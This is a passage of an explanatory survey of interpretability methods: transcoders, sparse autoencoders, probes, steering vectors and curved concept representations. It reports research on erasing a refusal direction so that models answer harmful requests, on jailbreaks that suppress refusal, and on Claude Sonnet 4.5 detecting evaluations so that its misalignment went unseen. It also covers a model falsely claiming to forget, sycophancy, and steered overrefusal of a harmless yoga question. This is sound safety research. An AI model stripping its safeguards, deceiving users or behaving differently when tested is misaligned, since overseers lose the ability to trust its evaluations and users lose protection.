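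A transcoder has almost the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a computation instead of a vector. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and the transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output through a sparse code. This helps researchers trace how one latent affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one is its strength on the current input multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection in the model. Transcoder latents were also no harder to interpret, since in a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 from a transcoder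 and 38 from an autoencoder. Researchers now use transcoders on a larger scale, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents for each layer.

### How latents get names

After training, a latent is only a number in a list, with one direction for reading and another for writing. To name it, researchers run the language model and the encoder over a large collection of text and save the passages in which the latent is strongest. They then ask a language model what the passages have in common.

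Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model. For each latent, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly out of 1.7 million sentences, marked the token on which it was active, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description. Some descriptions are specific, such as "references to keyboard keys and shortcut notations". Others read more like lists. One covers file extensions, abbreviations, and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which suggests that the latent responds to several unrelated things or that the naming failed.

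A description of a latent is more convincing if it predicts the latent's activations. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent would activate on each token of 60 new nine-token snippets. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predicted strengths and the real ones. Both the examples and the snippets included weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one when only its strongest activations are examined. Claude's predictions were considerably better for latents than for the model's neurons.

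Bricken and colleagues also tested whether an explanation predicts what a latent does to the model's output. Using the explanation, Claude had to decide whether a given token was among those the latent makes most likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test is harder to dismiss because the autoencoder has no access to the model's output during training. If the latents only reflected patterns in the text, we would have little reason to expect their explanations to predict their effects.

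In the third comparison, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. None of these scores proves that a particular name is accurate.

The procedure needs inputs that a language model can read. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with embeddings of satellite pixels, which have to be interpreted using maps of what is on the ground. They compared each latent with published maps sorted into 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. For one set of embeddings, 88 per cent of the latents matched at most one group, and most of those matched none. The median entry of the original dense vectors matched 12 groups.

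A control autoencoder, trained with a dictionary of fixed random directions, had similarly selective latents. Selectivity alone therefore does not show that a dictionary has found anything in the data, so it is not strong evidence for the sparse code. The learned dictionaries were more accurate, leaving about an eighth as much of the variance unexplained.

### From 512 neurons to millions of latents

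Bricken and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on it and focused on one with 4,096. Its best-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which accounted for only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

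They repeated the procedure on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of the resulting latents each responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. In this case, the original model's richer features seem to depend on what it had learned, not just on regularities in the text.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. The researchers found latents for famous people, countries, sarcasm and errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although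 the dictionaries were trained only on text.

The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is the best-known example. It was strongest on references to the bridge, and it was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language shown. Templeton and colleagues then held it at ten times its highest observed strength while the model answered unrelated questions, which pushed the activation vector far in the latent's direction. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result supports the name independently, because the name came from texts in which the latent was active, while the test used prompts in which it normally was not. But no ordinary text activates the latent nearly that strongly, so the demonstration shows what happens when the direction is exaggerated but not how the model normally uses it.

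Templeton and colleagues tested the latent for code errors more thoroughly. It responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid input, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These opposite effects are better evidence than a single dramatic change in behaviour.

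In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Their main engineering advance was reducing the share of dead latents to 7 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They started training with the matched encoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones fail to reconstruct. Reconstruction error fell steadily as they used more computing power, but larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

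Neither team considered low reconstruction error the real goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible vector its own latent. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Finding all the features in every layer with the methods of 2024 would have taken more computing power than training the model.

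Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one such model. One latent produced 82 of the 100 strongest activations when the model reasoned through easy mathematics problems, and all 100 on the hardest. When they suppressed the three most active latents during reasoning, the model's mathematical formatting deteriorated, and suppressing one of the three also made the text longer and more repetitive. These latents clearly affect the model's output, but removing the largest components of a vector is likely to cause damage whatever they represent.

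### What a dictionary offers without labels

To build a linear probe or take a difference in means, someone has to choose a concept and collect examples with and without it. Training a sparse autoencoder requires neither step, and one training run yields millions of candidate directions. According to Templeton and colleagues, finding the relevant ones for a new question then usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. In a few case studies, they also computed a difference in means from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They acknowledged that this is little evidence of how probes perform with a proper set of examples.

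The stronger argument for dictionaries is that they can contain concepts nobody thought to look for. In one experiment, a latent for internal conflict was active when Claude 3 Sonnet falsely stated that it had forgotten a word. Increasing that latent's activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not really forget. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that this concept would be involved, and a researcher building probes one at a time would have had to think of it first.

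Guessing the wrong concept can also mislead researchers. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute over a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here" and concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. The network turned out to have directions for "the current player has a piece here" instead. Researchers training a dictionary would not have had to choose between the two descriptions in advance.

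An inventory of this size is hard to use because people can examine only a small fraction of the latents. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that the main difficulty is now exploring features rather than learning them. They therefore turn each latent's written description into a dense embedding and arrange the embeddings on a map, so that a person can start from a broad region such as punctuation and zoom in on a rare latent for dashes.

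## The case for one dense direction per concept

Someone who already knows which concept matters may not need a dictionary. Training one takes a lot of compute, and the concept may still have no latent of its own. They can instead collect a few hundred labelled examples, fit a single dense vector to the concept, and test it on further labelled examples. This vector can use everything in the activation vector, including whatever a sparse code would fail to reconstruct. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect harmful text better than single neurons do.

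### Fitting a vector and using it

The simplest method is the difference in means. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the average vectors of the examples with and without the concept, the direction is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference between the two groups' averages, d, separates their average readings more than any other direction of the same length. Adding d to every example without the concept moves that group's average exactly onto the other's. The formula doesn't account for how widely the examples scatter around their averages.

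A logistic probe turns a weighted sum into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log p over the examples with the concept and −log(1 − p) over those without it. For an example with the concept, −log p is 0.11 if the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains another common probe, the linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

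The two methods can give different directions on the same data. Suppose again that a network represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), that happy texts are happy at strength 2, and that half the texts in each group are happy. The difference in means is then (1, 0), because happiness cancels out. But a happy text without a cat gets a reading of 1.2 along this direction, and an unhappy text about a cat gets only 1, so no threshold separates the groups. A logistic probe moves towards a multiple of (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and so separates the groups perfectly. The difference in means is still the better choice for steering here, because adding (1, −0.75) to a vector would add some "cat" but also remove 0.94 units of "happy".

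*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tested classifiers on true and false statements and found logistic regression and the support vector machine the most accurate. The difference in means did reasonably well, and a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than the linear classifiers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) recommends the difference in means as the better way to identify the direction of truth. Both findings can hold because the most accurate classifier's direction can differ from the direction the network uses to represent truth.

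To steer a model, one adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. One can also erase a direction r of length one by subtracting however much of it the vector contains:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

For x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so erasing r from x means subtracting 2r. This leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with r. The formula for the difference in means doesn't include the model's output, so only an experiment can show whether steering with it changes the model's behaviour as intended.

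### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports such an experiment on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models answer ordinary requests but decline harmful ones. For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means at every layer for each token between the instruction and the reply. They then tested these candidate vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing little else.

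Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Erasing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse more often when given 100 harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

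Using fewer than 400 instructions per model, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. They showed that removing it removes most refusals and that adding it makes the model refuse. This is stronger evidence than a probe with perfect accuracy, which would only have shown that the model represents harmful and harmless instructions differently.

Results varied more on a second set of 159 harmful requests. When the researchers built the erasure into the weights, Qwen 7B complied with 79 per cent of the requests with its default system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) and 75 per cent without it. Llama-2 7B complied with 80 per cent without its system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, but only 23 per cent with it. In Llama-2, something other than the erased direction could evidently still cause refusals.

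Later research found that more than one direction can control refusal. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though less so between related kinds of refusal. Yet steering with any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. A sparse autoencoder helped explain why, showing that the directions shared a core of refusal latents and differed in latents that affected the style of the refusal. A single direction can therefore turn refusal up or down, but it combines components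 that a sparse autoencoder can separate.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors apply the same method to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Chen and colleagues' procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It automatically extracts activations for two contrasting groups and takes the difference in means. Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait or, with a negative α, to suppress one that further training accidentally introduced. Later researchers made a vector for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension and found that the ten vectors could be combined.

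It is less clear that each trait has its own direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers compared a vector made for sycophancy with vectors for general roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". The best role vectors achieved 68 per cent of the sycophancy vector's reduction in the preference for sycophantic answers in a Gemma model, and 98 per cent in a Qwen model. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector, so a vector can evidently steer a behaviour well without being the only direction that does, although both kinds may act through the same mechanism later in the model.

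The label on a vector can also cover several kinds of behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the output of models steered towards "evil" into four types: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a challenge, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. The mixture was stable, and the prompts used to extract the vector partly explained it. Different prompts might therefore give a vector for a somewhat different "evil".

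Even for one concept in one model, the direction depends on the layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) used pairs of matched sentences to compute the difference in means for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models, then divided each model's layers into regions around the points where the two groups of sentences were furthest apart relative to their scatter. The directions at the first and last layers of a region had an average dot product of 0.285, compared with the roughly 0.97 expected from estimation error alone. The directions do matter to later computation, since erasing one reduced the separation between the groups by 66 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. But no single layer or region accounted for the whole effect. A full description of a concept therefore needs several vectors, though still far fewer than a dictionary contains.

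### When the examples differ in more than the concept

The main weakness of a fitted direction is that it captures every average difference between the two groups of examples, including unintended ones. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the second is 1 for formal text and 0 for informal text. If every example with the concept is formal and every example without it is informal, the group means are (2, 1) and (0, 0), and their difference gives the direction (2, 1). A formal text without the concept has the vector (0, 1), so it scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 when it should score 0.

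A threshold halfway between the groups, at 2.5, would still classify this text correctly. But a very formal text, (0, 3), would score 3 and cause a false alarm, and an informal text that contains the concept at half strength, (1, 0), would score 2 and go undetected. Steering with (2, 1) would add the concept but also make the output more formal. A logistic probe trained on the same examples would have the same fault. More test examples from the same source would not reveal the fault, because they would contain the same coincidence and the probe would classify them all correctly.

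This happens in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary classifier probes with probes trained on features that merely accompany a concept, and found that the ordinary ones are often highly accurate but rely heavily on such features. The data used to find the refusal direction had a similar flaw, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues later separated the two properties. They found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it, and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues had reduced the problem by choosing their vector for its effect on refusals, but anyone using it to detect harmful requests could miss these jailbreaks.

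Defenders of fitted directions reply that better examples solve much of the problem. If the texts without the concept are formal too, their mean becomes (0, 1), the direction becomes (2, 0), and the formal text scores 0, as it should. Researchers therefore write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and test the direction on texts that lack the features that usually accompany the concept. But matching the texts removes only the differences the researchers thought to control for.

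A latent can also mix the concept with the formal tone. If the two nearly always occur together in the training text, one latent along (2, 1) can take the place of two separate ones, as "sidewalktree" did for "sidewalk" and "tree". A dictionary has the advantage of training on far more varied text, in which a coincidence among 128 examples would probably have many exceptions. But a researcher who discovers the coincidence can correct 128 examples and recompute the dense direction almost at once, while correcting a dictionary is much harder.

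Better examples do not show whether the network uses the concept. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained to classify pictures of clothes, each tinted one of ten colours. Even when the colours were random and so did not help with the task, a linear probe could read them from the network's activations. A better test of use is to erase or add a direction and observe what the network does, as Arditi and colleagues did.

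### Known targets and the laboratories' priorities

Fitting a direction also requires someone to know what to look for. A dictionary can be learned without that knowledge, which was its advantage in the case of Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for internal conflict. Automatic extraction reduces the work needed to produce each vector, but a person still has to name the trait.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommends building a dataset instead when there is already a clear thing to study. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now considers it a mistake to have measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt vectors at a given sparsity. It could not say what a lower but still nonzero error meant in practice. It learned more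 from trying the autoencoders on particular tasks, where the results were often disappointing, and it gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

The DeepMind team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger safety goal, and tries simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests had shown a misalignment rate of 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model could often detect that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The DeepMind team says sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector. This is good evidence that a single direction can be useful in a real audit, but it is one case, and the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

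A method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason, much as it can with confounded examples. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's post, objects that the post never explains how to notice when a task has stopped tracking the real goal. A commenter on the post argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity with no application in view. The team accepts that this might be true, but expects researchers to do plenty of curiosity-driven work anyway.

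Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. It did so partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour.

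These reasons concern what safety work now needs, not whether dictionaries or single directions represent concepts better. A fitted direction suits monitoring a model for a known problem, but a dictionary is more useful when an investigation into why a model misbehaved begins without a known concept. The team was still publishing work on dictionaries during the year of the change. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a post on a new variety of sparse autoencoder, and the post described the method as "a valuable tool".

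## The case that many concepts are curved shapes

Fitted directions and latents both represent a concept as something an input has more or less of. This suits sycophancy or Arabic script, but not the days of the week. Wednesday is not more of a day than Tuesday, and the days form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday. Colours, dates and ages also have some values that are closer together than others. Some researchers therefore represent these concepts as concept manifolds, which are curved shapes with few dimensions where each point represents one value.

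### Days on a circle

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius one, in calendar order. The dot product with Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday, so it does not distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. Other directions would give all seven days different values, but no single direction can preserve the order of a cycle. Two perpendicular directions together can, and moving forward two days is then the same rotation from any starting day.

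*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when such a shape is one feature instead of several simpler ones. A shape is reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 after any rotation. When x is 1, for example, y must be 0.

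"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to look for irreducible features. It grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the results. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

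The causal test used 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the word "Monday" to Monday's point on a circle. They then replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, which removed other traces of Monday. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did. Two coordinates were therefore nearly enough to specify the day in the prompt.

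Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, describes this as refuting the one-dimensional linear representation hypothesis. It does contradict the claim that every concept has a single direction. It does not contradict the rest of the hypothesis, because the circle lies in a flat plane and the activation vector can still be a sum of such parts.

The test also doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into plain addition problems, the model output the month question's total, or that total plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never output a month. The addition does use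 circles, but they represent numbers, not the calendar, and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same model to make these number circles more regular, without training it on any answers. Its accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent they reached by training on answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to 37.3 per cent. Making the circles more regular was a useful training target, but the gain depended on changes elsewhere in the activations.

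### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in each line. They averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 per cent of their variance. The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single direction would, and it needs far fewer dimensions than 150 perpendicular directions. Replacing the six coordinates with those of a different count changed where the model broke the line.

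Ten latents follow the same curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They found the mechanism through the latents but understood it more easily through the curve, because some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with another. They call the extra pieces and interactions in the sparse description a "complexity tax".

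A linear probe also predicted the character count, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variance, but this does not by itself show that the model represents the count along a line.

### Capturing a shape or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the sparse sum of directions to curved shapes. In their "additive mixture of manifolds", an activation vector is

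x = f1(m1) + f2(m2) + ...

where each m is a position on one shape, and f gives the vector for that position. Only a few shapes contribute to any input. The vector for "It was 30 degrees on Wednesday" might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle. If a shape is just a ray from the origin, its term is a strength times a fixed direction, so the earlier model of sparse features is a special case. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

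A sparse autoencoder captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. It tiles the shape if different latents are active on different parts of it. Tiling is called shattering if the sets of active latents hardly overlap from one part to the next, and dilution if they overlap heavily but no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole shape.

Their theorem gives conditions for capturing a shape. The shape must lie in a space of k dimensions, and the dictionary must contain k directions that span this space. The dot product between any two directions in the dictionary must have an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle, which needs two dimensions, and 1/11 for a curve that needs six. If the autoencoder also reconstructs the shape with a small error, an idealised encoder using the same dictionary captures it with an error of similar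 size.

The limit comes from interference. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between two different directions, and let s be the strength of the strongest of the k correct directions. The other k − 1 correct directions can reduce its reading by at most (k − 1)μs, leaving at least s − (k − 1)μs. A wrong direction can have a reading of at most kμs. The strongest correct direction therefore has a higher reading than any wrong one whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

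The idealised encoder is a version of matching pursuit that allows negative strengths. A standard sparse autoencoder doesn't allow them, so two latents can only reach the wedge between their directions, and rebuilding a whole circle around the origin takes at least three latents in its plane. But among any three directions in a plane, at least two have a dot product with an absolute value of 0.5 or more, which is above the limit of 1/3. The theorem therefore shows what is possible with a good dictionary, but doesn't establish that an ordinary encoder will achieve it.

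To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at once. The shapes shattered when very few latents were active and became diluted when many were. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents, or one per shape on average. Most of the shapes need two to four dimensions, so the setting that gives the most compact groups cannot rebuild the inputs exactly.

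They then trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. Accuracy kept improving well after there were more latents than the shape had dimensions, a sign of dilution. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

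This result does not rule out sparse codes, because a code that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge. Peng and colleagues had likewise argued that ordinary atoms with correlated strengths can trace a curve. The disagreement is therefore about how easily people can read that geometry from individual latents. A person looking at one latent for years ending in 7 would not learn that the model arranges the years in order, and steering with that latent may push the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why different training runs find different latents, since there are many ways to tile the same shape.

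### Putting the pieces back together

To find which latents belong to the same shape, Bhalla and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each pattern of activity as

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢ sᵢ over all latents)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Given the states of all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Two latents that are correlated only because both accompany a third would have a coupling near zero.

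| How the code represents the shape | Active latents | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group for every point | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Different latents for each stretch | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Many overlapping latents | Positive and negative |

Strong couplings, whether positive or negative, suggest that latents belong to the same concept. For example, a "Monday" latent and a "Tuesday" latent may almost never be active at once, which is evidence that they are values of one concept.

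On the artificial data, this method recovered the known shapes. In Llama, the researchers tested it on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while the similarity of the latents' directions did not. But the test was small, and a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, worked about as well as the couplings. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because latents with mixed responses blur the groups.

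### Which shapes an encoder can pick out

The design of the encoder also affects which concepts get their own latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design assumes a particular geometry and misses concepts that don't fit it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose mild, medium and strong versions of a property lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No such latent can respond to "medium" alone, because any flat boundary with 2 on its active side also has 1 or 3 on that side.

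In a TopK autoencoder, a stronger latent can displace a weaker one, which allows more complicated boundaries. But every input gets the same number of latents, whether its concept needs one dimension or twenty. The team's own summary, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), reports that on artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched a concept poorly if no flat boundary could separate it from the others. It also reports that TopK had large errors on clusters whose concepts had more dimensions than it had active latents.

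An alternative called SpaDE stores a point for each latent and makes the latent's strength depend on how close the activation vector is to that point. A latent for "medium" can then have its point at 2. The number of active latents also varies between inputs. SpaDE's latents were more selective in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model tested on ten classes of images.

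Concepts that do not fit a design can still appear in its latents. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found latents selective for particular days in several designs, although the boundaries between the days differed. SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance there. Bhalla and colleagues also show why stored points are poorly suited to sums of shapes. Each point has to represent a combination, such as "30 degrees on Wednesday", so seven days and ten temperatures would need 70 points instead of 17.

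### Whether anything lies between two days

Seven points arranged in a circle could lie on a continuous circle, or they could be seven separate features sharing a plane, like the pentagon in the toy models of superposition. To distinguish the two, researchers have to find out whether the positions between the days mean anything.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 in small steps from the average vector for one day to the average vector for the next, and the probabilities of the two days changed smoothly. However, the steps followed a straight line between neighbouring averages, and two separate day features could produce the same smooth change.

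*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight paths at layer 28 of the same model. Steering along a curve fitted through the seven averages moved the answer through the days in order. Steering along a straight path between distant days made the answer jump between non-neighbouring days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. This is good evidence that the order of the days matters for steering. It is weaker evidence about the gaps between them, because layer 28 is close to the output, where changes in the activations translate fairly directly into changes in the probabilities.

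Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states. They then looked for anything that might lie between the days.

Time of day was the obvious candidate for what the positions between days on the circle represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

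When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between them, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. In excerpts from web pages, the vectors for each day were widely scattered until the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all the days. The vectors then formed seven distinct clusters.

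If weekdays are seven separate states, a sparse code with one latent per day describes them well, and the overlaps between the latents' directions can still encode the days' order. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are inherently discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. They also note that low sensitivity to steering may not be a reliable sign of a separate state.

### How much of a model is continuous

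No one has measured what share of a model's concepts are continuous. Bhalla and colleagues call curved shapes ubiquitous, but their evidence comes from nine concepts, and they could have expected nearly all of these to vary along a scale or in a cycle. They list four of the nine, including temperature and age, as lines, though a line can still bend. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the line for age is curved. Distances along the fitted curve correlated at 0.999 with differences in the model's output, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

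Searches that don't start from a chosen concept have found fewer examples. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the circle for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Their method may have missed some, or there may be "truly not that many".

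*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that, in vision models, blocks of directions describe activations more compactly than single directions, and that the concepts these blocks recover typically have two to four dimensions. This suggests that a single direction is often too simple to represent a visual concept. But a concept with several dimensions is not necessarily continuous, and the result may not hold for language models.

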